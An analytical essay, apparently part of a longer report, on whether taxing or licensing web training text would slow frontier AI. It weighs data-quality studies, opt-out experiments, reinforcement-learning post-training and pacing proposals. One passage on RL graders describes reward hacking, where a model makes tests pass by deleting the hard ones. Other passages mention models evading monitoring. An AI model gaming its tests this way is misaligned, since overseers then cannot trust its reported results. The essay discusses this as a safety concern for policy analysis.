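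Under a tax per token, a developer training on 6 billion tokens would owe the same for the 2019 dataset as for the 2025 one. The tax would discourage selection only if it also counted the pages a developer collected and threw away. A developer that kept one page in ten would then owe ten times as much. Sammet and Wale used the raw 45 TB figure for GPT-3, which would have had this effect, apparently by accident.

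Selection has a limit too, because a developer can pick the best pages from an archive only once. Patel and Han describe selection as using up a finite stock. They did not test synthetic data or newly collected human writing, which could add to that stock.

They also give reasons why better data may matter less to frontier developers. A small model has limited capacity, so learning from bad pages leaves less room for good ones, while a large model may have room for almost anything. Frontier developers also train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the usual rule recommends. A strict filter would leave them so little text that they would have to repeat it dozens of times.

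Small runs may also understate the value of better recipes. Many changes to model design mainly stop very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, and those problems don't arise at 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han carefully tuned only one training setting, the learning rate. They add that tests of coding or problem-solving would probably favour different data.

Selection still makes a large difference in much larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia experiments on models with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, nearly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score on ten tests was 53.2 with the FineWeb-Edu dataset, 57.0 with DCLM and 60.1 with the best part of Nemotron-CC. This spread was larger than the gain from the change in model design that the paper tests. All three datasets come from Common Crawl, but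 Nemotron-CC includes pages that a model has rewritten, so part of its lead comes from synthetic text.

### Data progress or algorithmic progress

Forecasters often attribute AI progress to more compute and to "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of this second category is really progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, a family of Chinese models that performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design. Millidge relied on his experience in the field and gave little detailed evidence, but he suggested testing this by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, and bet that the data would matter more than the design. Patel and Han's result supports his argument.

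The Qwen3 example combines the effects of better text and more text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) lists MMLU scores of 77.0% for Qwen3 8B and 45.8% for Llama 2 7B, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times the 2 trillion that Meta used for Llama 2 7B.

Millidge's idea of better data also extends beyond web pages to synthetic mathematics and code, exam-style questions, and material from paid experts. He compares the models to pupils whose parents have drilled them for an exam since birth. If he is right, data matters a great deal, but a charge on web text would leave out much of the data that matters.

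*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, matched two later model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on the HellaSwag test using about a tenth of the compute. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously explains the difference.

Better training data might explain some of the gains in pretraining. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were trained on the Pile. When Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on different datasets, the one trained on the Pile scored 35.8% on HellaSwag and the one trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, scored 48.2%. On MMLU, however, the two were only 1.3 points apart. The gain from changing the training data can therefore be large on one test and much smaller on another.

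Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with Millidge's. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct this gain from its parts, using small training runs and extrapolating to a run of about 10²² operations:

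| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7 times |
| Other changes, whose gains do not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The change in advice is the only item that consists of training on more text. It makes up about 16% of the total, measured in logarithms so that the parts add up. Even this share is right only if developers had been following Kaplan and colleagues' advice until then, which is unclear for many models.

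Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets themselves. From other studies, they estimated that better data gave at most a threefold gain, which they considered too uncertain to include in the total. They note that the DCLM paper claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset, but that most of the older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another.

Their total is also uncertain. The largest transformer in their scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and changing the measured difference between LSTMs and transformers by 25% can move the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930.

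Much of the apparent conflict comes from the periods covered and the measure used. The reconstruction starts in 2012, before the transformer existed, while Patel and Han start in 2019, when it was already standard. The reconstruction also measures loss on a single dataset, which is a poor way to detect the benefits of choosing different text. One of its co-authors has said that the paper neither shows that data fills the remaining gap nor explains broader improvements in ability.

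Both studies found modest efficiency gains from refinements to the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the main changes since 2017, their small model became only 1.33 times less efficient. The studies differ on the size of the gain from data, and neither measured it in frontier models.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers both explanations and thinks each plays an important part. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, counting post-training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain such a large gain. He also points to a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute, which favours better data over gains that depend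 on scale. But some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic text, so he is not convinced that the figures fit this explanation.

Estimates of efficiency progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and used it to track efficiency. Aaron Scher looked for models that matched older ones with less compute. Parker Whitfill and two co-authors fitted a statistical model, as an earlier paper by Ho had done. Whitfill had argued that the earlier paper could overstate progress by a factor of up to nine because it assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date.

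| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, data only | 1.5 times | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Patel and Han, data and recipes together | 1.6 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without data | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho's earlier paper (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and co-authors | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
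| Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The narrow ranges for Patel and Han cover only the noise in their own small experiments. Similar figures can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known estimates of about three- to fourfold a year and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third the cost of running one.

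The faster efficiency improves, the less time a charge would delay a developer. A charge that doubled the cost of training would cause a delay of 7.6 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, but about 18 months if it improved 1.57-fold a year, which is Patel and Han's combined rate.

### Training without sites that opt out

Researchers can also test the value of web text by removing some of it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages from Common Crawl, and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the dataset by 8%. They trained one model on the full dataset and one on the reduced dataset, each with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

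The average score on ten tests was 42.5 with all the pages and 42.8 without the blocked ones. Most of the improvement is noise from one test where both models were close to guessing. With that test left out, the model trained without the blocked pages scored about 0.3 points lower. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the text, gave an average of 42.6.

Losing the blocked sites did little damage partly because other sites republish the same material. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with New York Times articles. These were about three quarters as common in the reduced dataset as in the full one. Some specific knowledge did disappear. The model trained without blocked sites answered 27.5% of questions about New York Times articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the other model. It was also worse at facts from tables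 and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead it.

The clearest loss was in medicine. The researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens excluding blocked sites, then trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical pages from those sites. Adding the pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on facts about health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. When they repeated the test earlier in training, after 90 billion tokens, the first score did not improve and the second rose by only 0.6, so a short training run can miss a loss that appears later.

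*Apertus* (2025) applied the same kind of filter to a much larger project, an open Swiss model. It removed pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers at the time of filtering, including pages collected in older crawls, and lost more text in English than in other languages. The remaining text was still enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. This shows that such a project is feasible, but no identical model was trained on the unfiltered text, so how much the filter reduced the model's ability is unknown.

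The loss could grow if more sites opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that website software and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of all robots.txt files. A few software companies could therefore change the default for many sites at once.

### Training only on openly licensed text

An open licence lets anyone use and share a work, including commercially. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, an 8 TB dataset, from openly licensed and public domain works. It includes research papers, code, government documents, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of online videos. They excluded text written by models trained on unlicensed material.

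Filtering and removing duplicates left 1.8 TB, or about 460 billion tokens. The researchers then drew more heavily on the better sources, using many of them six times, and used only a quarter of the patents. Only about 9% of the resulting training mix came from Common Crawl.

"The Common Pile v0.1" reports results for two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, trained on its dataset of public domain and openly licensed text. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, compared with 53.4 for Meta's first Llama model of the same size. The one trained on 2 trillion tokens averaged 57.4, compared with 55.8 for Llama 2.

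Comma's lead comes from its strength in programming. Without the two coding tests, the smaller run averages 58.9 to Llama's 59.9, and the larger one 60.6 to Llama 2's 62.1. The Llama models also date from 2023, and web datasets have improved since then. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8, and the one trained on FineWeb averaged 43.7. The Common Pile model did slightly better on MMLU but was more than 8 points behind on HellaSwag, perhaps because its training data contains few personal blogs and pages about hobbies.

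| Text removed | Parameters | Training tokens | Score with unrestricted text | Score with restricted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that block AI crawlers | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Those sites and news publishers | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 42.5 | 42.6 |
| All text without an open licence (compared with FineWeb) | 1.7 billion | 28 billion | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| All text without an open licence (compared with Llama) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 54.7 |
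| All text without an open licence (compared with Llama 2) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 57.4 |

The studies used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

*MixtureVitae* (2025) narrowed the gap by combining mostly permissively licensed text with instructions and worked reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this mix caught up with models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM as training approached 300 billion tokens, but the model trained on Nemotron-CC remained ahead.

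These results suggest that a useful model needs little text from a general web crawl. *It's All Training* offers similar evidence from a synthetic dataset, although neither of the paper's comparison models was trained on an ordinary crawl, and both did no better than guessing on MMLU.

### What books and newspapers add

Licensing rules could have more effect on books and newspapers, whose owners are well placed to demand payment. *Stacked from One* (2026) compared models that continued their pretraining with and without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that is no longer available online. The models without it were worse at predicting text. The researchers suggest that professional authors' writing is clearer and more coherent than most other text. However, some of the test material came from old novels, which would favour a model trained on more books.

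*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding newspapers to the training data of Norwegian models raised average performance by 6.4% over the base model, and adding nonfiction books raised it by 3.2%. Adding fiction lowered it by 1.4% but made the model's writing more varied.

Training on newspapers helped in Norwegian, but Fan and colleagues found that leaving them out hardly hurt an English model. The web has much less Norwegian text, so fewer other pages can replace a missing article. A licensing rule might therefore harm models in smaller languages more than it harms the English abilities of frontier models, which are the main concern of people who want to slow AI down.

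### What small models cannot show

The experiments that removed text did not create a shortage of it. Fan and colleagues trained both of their models on 100 billion tokens, so they tested whether particular pages mattered rather than whether a developer could manage with less text. The Comma models came closer to a shortage, because the second had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, but its training run used only about one six-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

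A frontier developer limited to open text would need about 72 passes over the filtered Common Pile to match DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, even unlimited repetition would make that text worth only about 7 trillion unique tokens. The part of the loss due to limited data would then be at least 70% higher than with DeepSeek's dataset. The supply of open text is growing from a small base, since about half of the Common Pile was created after 2020.

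Experiments on small models also provide little evidence about the abilities that worry people most. The models in the opt-out experiment scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so we cannot infer from them whether removing the same pages would affect a frontier model's ability to plan or do research.

Data from OpenAI gives a partial view of pretraining at the frontier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Because the test text is code, the trend may be different for ordinary prose. The supply of web text grows by only a few per cent a year, so newly written pages are unlikely to explain the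 change. OpenAI may have used larger training runs, better data selection, more synthetic text or better model designs, but the loss figures alone can't show which mattered most.

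## How much current progress comes from training beyond web text

Pretraining loss measures a model before post-training, but some of developers' largest gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning (RL) during post-training. A charge on scraped text would add little to the cost of RL, because the model generates most of the text it learns from at that stage. How much the charge could slow a developer therefore depends on how much of the developer's progress still comes from pretraining.

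### How a model writes its own training material

RL works best on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a bug in some software. The model writes 16 attempts, and a program runs the software's tests on each one. An attempt that passes scores 1, and one that fails scores 0. In a common version of the method, the developer compares each score with the average for the group:

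advantage = score − average score

If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. Over many thousands of tasks, the model develops habits that tend to raise its score, such as checking its work before answering.

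When a program can grade a model's attempts, nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human Go games, but its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. Language models can't start from nothing this way, because they need to know a good deal before any of their attempts at, say, fixing a bug will succeed. There is also much ordinary work that no program can grade reliably.

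An RL environment consists of a task, something for the model to act on and a grader that scores its attempts. For a coding task, the model might work on a copy of a software project through a command line, with hidden tests as the grader. Other environments imitate a web browser or an office's email system. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

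An Epoch AI essay puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's data spending in the billions of dollars and mentions that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has more than $1 billion in revenue. These sums also cover expert writing and other material, so they are only a rough upper limit on spending on environments.

A tax on scraped text would miss nearly all of this. If the bug report is 500 tokens long and each attempt runs to 20,000, the 16 attempts produce 320,000 tokens, or 640 for every token of the report. If DeepSeek used 50 million human-written tokens for R1's reasoning training, a tax at the data broker's rate of $750 per million tokens would come to $37,500. Taxing the tokens R1 generated for its own training at the same rate would add $750 million per trillion tokens.

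Licensing could apply to training environments that developers build from other people's software. But a developer can commission new tasks or have a model write them, as DeepSeek does.

### Similar pretraining, very different models

Developers rarely disclose how they divide compute between the stages of training. Outside estimates suggest that xAI's Grok 4 used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but Epoch AI finds too little public data to work out a trend. Comparing models with similar pretraining loss gives a better idea of what post-training adds.

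Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, made this comparison on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set the losses that OpenAI had just published beside Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

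| OpenAI model | Reasoning model? | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | About 0.876 | 137 |

Reasoning models learn through RL to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. Some of the gain comes from the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer, but without RL they would use that compute much less effectively. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

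OpenAI's graph covers a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. However, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that time. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the graph could hide some improvement if OpenAI did not correct for the change.

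Progress on broader measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI, which dates the change to April 2024. That is five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1, so either the date is imprecise or RL was not the only cause. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

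The two leading developers sped up at different times. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, the AI writer nostalgebraist points out that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speedup to coding agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in early 2025, which weakens this explanation, though Anthropic could still have begun RL on a much larger scale afterward.

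### What pretraining still contributes

GPT-4.5 is good evidence that pretraining matters too. Neither it nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model, but GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores 10 points higher. Kaplan thinks a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability but doesn't limit how much post-training can add.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining a larger role, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI's many other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

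A better base model may help RL partly because it succeeds more often at the start. If every attempt at a task fails, every score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^64, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance is 6% for a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries, 47% at one in a hundred and 96% at one in twenty. Better pretraining can therefore make a task useful for training when the model would otherwise almost never solve it, although a developer can also start with easier tasks and work upwards.

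OpenAI's recent models have improved in pretraining as well. Mowshowitz sees a large leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and Cotra and Denain date the start of the faster fall in loss to February 2026. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The drop from GPT-4o's loss to 0.76 is about five times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

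Part of the leap may have come from OpenAI catching up with its own research. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of improvements at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud in similar terms. Larger runs may well have used more text, but on this account a shortage of text had not been holding OpenAI back.

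Anthropic has also reached the frontier without the largest training runs. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That threshold is about a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. One reader there noted that Anthropic's very largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

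### Dividing the gains between the stages

Few people have tried to measure how much of recent progress comes from each stage. The experiment with old and new datasets in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) left out post-training altogether. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, published an estimate in November 2026 for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula:

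score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date

Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, which Ivanov adjusted to compare models that split text into different tokens. The constant c is the yearly rise in scores among models whose base models predict text equally well, and it came to 6.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on better pretraining. The result was much the same whether Ivanov tested the base models on code, web text or other material.

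By this estimate, about half of current progress would continue even if a charge on training data were high enough to stop base models from improving. If a lower charge halved the improvement that comes from pretraining, the yearly gain would fall from 13.3 points to 10.1, and developers would need about 16 months to achieve what they now achieve in 12.

Ivanov says that, statistical uncertainty aside, a freeze on pretraining could "at most" halve the speed of progress. The effect could be larger, because his formula simply adds the contributions of pretraining and post-training. If RL works better on stronger base models, post-training gains would eventually shrink once the base models stopped improving. The effect could also be smaller, because developers would move money and researchers into post-training, which could speed it up. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading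 companies, which, unlike open-weight developers, cannot learn from the outputs of stronger closed models.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

These questions matter in practice because of the 2026 debate about slowing down, known in the field as pacing. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

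A developer can respond to a data tax by training a larger model or making more passes over the same text. Neither would help under Pachocki's perplexity limit, which restricts the result of pretraining rather than one of its inputs. If developers could get around that limit through RL, they could also get around a data tax that way.

Kaplan raised this problem in his reply on 4 December. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A tax on parameters and data would probably also have fallen more heavily on GPT-4.5, since its pretraining run was larger. Kaplan also expects that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more RL. He would track models' abilities after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. None of these depends directly on how much text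 a developer used.

A tax would push developers towards RL less than a limit would, because they could still pay for more pretraining. In the earlier example, a charge of $10 per million unique tokens added $106 million to the cost of reaching the target loss. The developer would compare that with how much the same money could improve the model through RL. A licensing rule that made most text unavailable at any price would act more like a limit.

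The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports Pachocki's proposal but prefers other ways of slowing down. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could game the perplexity measure. A model that never predicts the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. A data tax does not have this weakness, since the bill doesn't depend on how well the model predicts text.

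Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, a stock of better methods that companies discover but cannot yet use. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, progress could jump. A data tax would probably create a smaller overhang because developers could use new methods immediately, but for the same reason it would slow them less.

Their most serious point for a data tax is that today's base models are plausibly good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could fully automate AI research. If so, a charge on text would come too late to prevent this, because developers could keep applying RL to models they had trained on free text without owing anything.

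Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity limit worthwhile because delay is valuable and companies could later extend the standard to post-training. The case for an incomplete measure is weaker for a data tax. The tax counts text, which RL hardly uses, so it is a poor starting point for rules on RL.

### What a six-week delay would achieve

Anthropic voluntarily put off pretraining its next model from November to January, according to a passage from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The essay also sets out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had already taken.

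Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its research during the delay, so it can keep improving its methods and existing models, then start the next run with better methods than it would have had in November.

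These two judgements can both be true, because a six-week delay can put a company behind its competitors without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

Lifland's estimate suggests that a delay in pretraining would not delay AI progress by the same amount. In the model, the six-week delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 5 to 7% of that time. At the same proportion, a charge that delayed pretraining by six months would postpone them by about nine to thirteen days. The proportion would probably be higher for a longer delay, because developers would run out of easy improvements to their existing models. Unlike Anthropic's delay, a charge could also reduce the money available for research.

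In the same model, restrictions on using AI to do AI research have larger effects. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If it kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

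The estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's assumption that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. On that assumption, a data tax has little effect because it leaves AI research running. If AI research speeds up less than the group expects, pretraining will remain a larger part of progress, and delaying it will matter more.

### Whether scarce text would favour more dangerous systems

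Kaplan's second objection to limiting only pretraining is that a shift towards RL "may be a more dangerous path". One reader of the 2022 LessWrong question about licensing had raised the same worry, though without full confidence. The reader thought models like GPT-3, which learn to predict human writing, were fairly benign compared with RL agents, which learn to do whatever earns a high score.

A grader can measure only part of what the developer wants. If a model makes a coding environment's tests pass by deleting the difficult ones, and the grader doesn't detect this, the model gets the same score as it would for fixing the bug, and training makes it more likely to delete tests again. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

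Another participant in the 2022 discussion also preferred language models to pure RL agents, but guessed that the first AGI would be a large language model with RL added. Such a system might need less sophisticated RL than an agent that learned everything by trial and error. The reply was that this combination would still be safer than a system like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board and video games without being given human examples or the rules. But the combination might also arrive sooner, because neither the language model nor the RL would have to reach AGI by itself.

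Developers went on to build that combination while text was almost free, so a charge would affect only how far they rely on RL. A modest charge might change little, because developers could train on existing text more times and get base models nearly as good. A severe shortage would matter more, but its effect on safety depends on how good a base model RL needs. If further RL gains require better base models than developers have now, scarce text would hold back RL as well, and their systems would be less capable. If today's base models are good enough, developers would keep them and do more RL, and more of each system's behaviour would come from training on scores that can reward the wrong thing.

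## Whether a data tax fits the harm and could be enforced

A data tax suits frontier AI much less well than a carbon tax suits carbon dioxide. Pollution taxes work well when the harm grows with the quantity taxed, many people cause it, and the state can measure what each of them does. Carbon dioxide meets all three conditions. A tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, millions of drivers and factories emit it, and a tax office can work out emissions from fuel sales.

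### How closely harm follows the number of tokens

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) write that a corrective tax should fall on something that is close to the harmful activity, that officials can verify and that the taxpayer can still reduce. They count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on others, but describe its probability and size as "inherently speculative".

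The number of tokens is a poor measure of that risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it outdated to think that the largest models drive AI risk, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites work showing that fairly small models can match larger ones if their training data is specific enough. Five billion tokens about breaking into computers might add more danger than 5 trillion tokens of shopping pages. At $10 per million tokens, a developer would owe $50,000 for the hacking material and $50 million for the shopping pages.

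Governments could instead tax the harm directly. In a lecture published by Marquette Today, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah proposes scoring AI programs on harms such as false statements and copyright infringement, then taxing each program according to its scores. This might work for harms that happen often enough to measure, but officials could not score a program for a catastrophe until after it had happened, when a tax would be too late to prevent it.

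For harms that economists cannot price, Baumol and Oates (1971) suggested in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection* that the state choose an acceptable level of pollution and adjust the tax until polluters meet it. A government could likewise set a maximum pace for frontier AI and raise the data tax whenever developers exceeded it. But if a river authority sets its charge too low and raises it the following year, the river will usually recover, whereas an AI company keeps whatever it trained before the tax went up.

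Even a tax that fits the harm poorly can raise money for oversight, which Faivre and Cen consider a good reason to tax AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received at most $10 million for fiscal year 2026. A tax of $10 per million tokens would raise $330 million from a single training run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens. A levy on revenue could fund the same work without anyone counting tokens.

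### The first developer to reach a new level

One reader who replied to Sammet and Wale thought the comparison with carbon fails because so few companies matter. A thousand motorists do a thousand times as much harm as one, but the first company to train a model at a new level of ability advances the frontier and adds more risk than companies that build similar models later. The reader argued that once GPT-5 exists, charging $1 billion for a model as powerful as ChatGPT makes no difference to the risk of catastrophe.

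The reader guessed that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning a race to AGI and that no more than 20 could meaningfully advance general AI. With so few companies, an international body could require each one to get permission before training a model more powerful than some measure of the state of the art.

The reader sketched an alternative levy based on the size of the leading model. The developer of any new model with at least 30% as many parameters as the leader would pay in proportion to the number of parameters above that threshold. If the leading model had 2 trillion parameters, the threshold would be 600 billion. A developer with a 1-trillion-parameter model would pay for 400 billion of them, and the developer of a model the size of GPT-3 would pay nothing. If the leading model then doubled to 4 trillion parameters, the threshold would rise to 1.2 trillion and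 the 1-trillion-parameter model would become exempt.

This levy would fall mainly on frontier developers without new legislation each year, but parameter count is a weak measure of which developers are ahead. The companies with the strongest models also keep their parameter counts secret, so the tax office would need confidential figures from all of them before it could set the threshold.

How much the first developer matters depends on the danger. If the main worry is a system that escapes human control, whoever builds it first does most of the harm. With misuse, every additional company that has a dangerous model and weak safeguards gives attackers another chance. Companies behind the leader also pressure it to hurry. The reader admitted that the whole objection rested on an intuition that harm depends on a model's size relative to the frontier.

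### When a limit works better than a price

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, works out when the state should tax an activity and when it should cap the amount. If the state knows everyone's costs, the choice makes no difference, because for every tax there is a cap with the same result. If it doesn't, it can't be sure how much of the activity will continue under a tax, or how much a cap will cost.

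Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a tax over a cap can be written as:

Δ = σ² / (2c²) × (c − b)

For cuts in training text, c is how fast the developer's cost of giving up another token rises as it cuts more, and b is how fast society's benefit from another cut falls. σ² is the variance of the state's error in estimating the cost. The tax is better when c is larger than b.

Suppose the state wants a developer to cut 10 trillion tokens from its training data. It expects the tenth trillion to cost the developer $10 million, and each further trillion to cost $1 million more than the one before. The true cost of each trillion is equally likely to be $4 million higher or lower than expected. The benefit of cutting the tenth trillion is also $10 million, so the state sets the tax at $10 million per trillion tokens. The developer cuts until another trillion would cost it more than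 the tax.

| Fall in benefit with each further trillion | Best cut if costs are high or low | Cut under the tax | Cut under the cap | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 6.7 or 13.3 trillion | 6 or 14 trillion | 10 trillion | Tax, by $6.4 million |
| $5 million | 9.3 or 10.7 trillion | 6 or 14 trillion | 10 trillion | Cap, by $32 million |

The benefit of slowing AI further falls quickly when there is a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. If AI becomes dangerous at a particular level of ability, staying below that level is worth a great deal and staying far below it is worth little more, so a cap is better than a tax. If every small increase in speed adds a small amount of risk, a tax works well. An unknown threshold falls between these two cases, because the expected harm rises gradually across the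 range where the threshold might be.

In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the size of the benefits affects the choice between a tax and a quantity limit only if costs and benefits move together. A company close to a very powerful model probably expects large profits from finishing it, so stopping is most expensive for the company just when stopping would do the most good, and under a tax the company pays and carries on.

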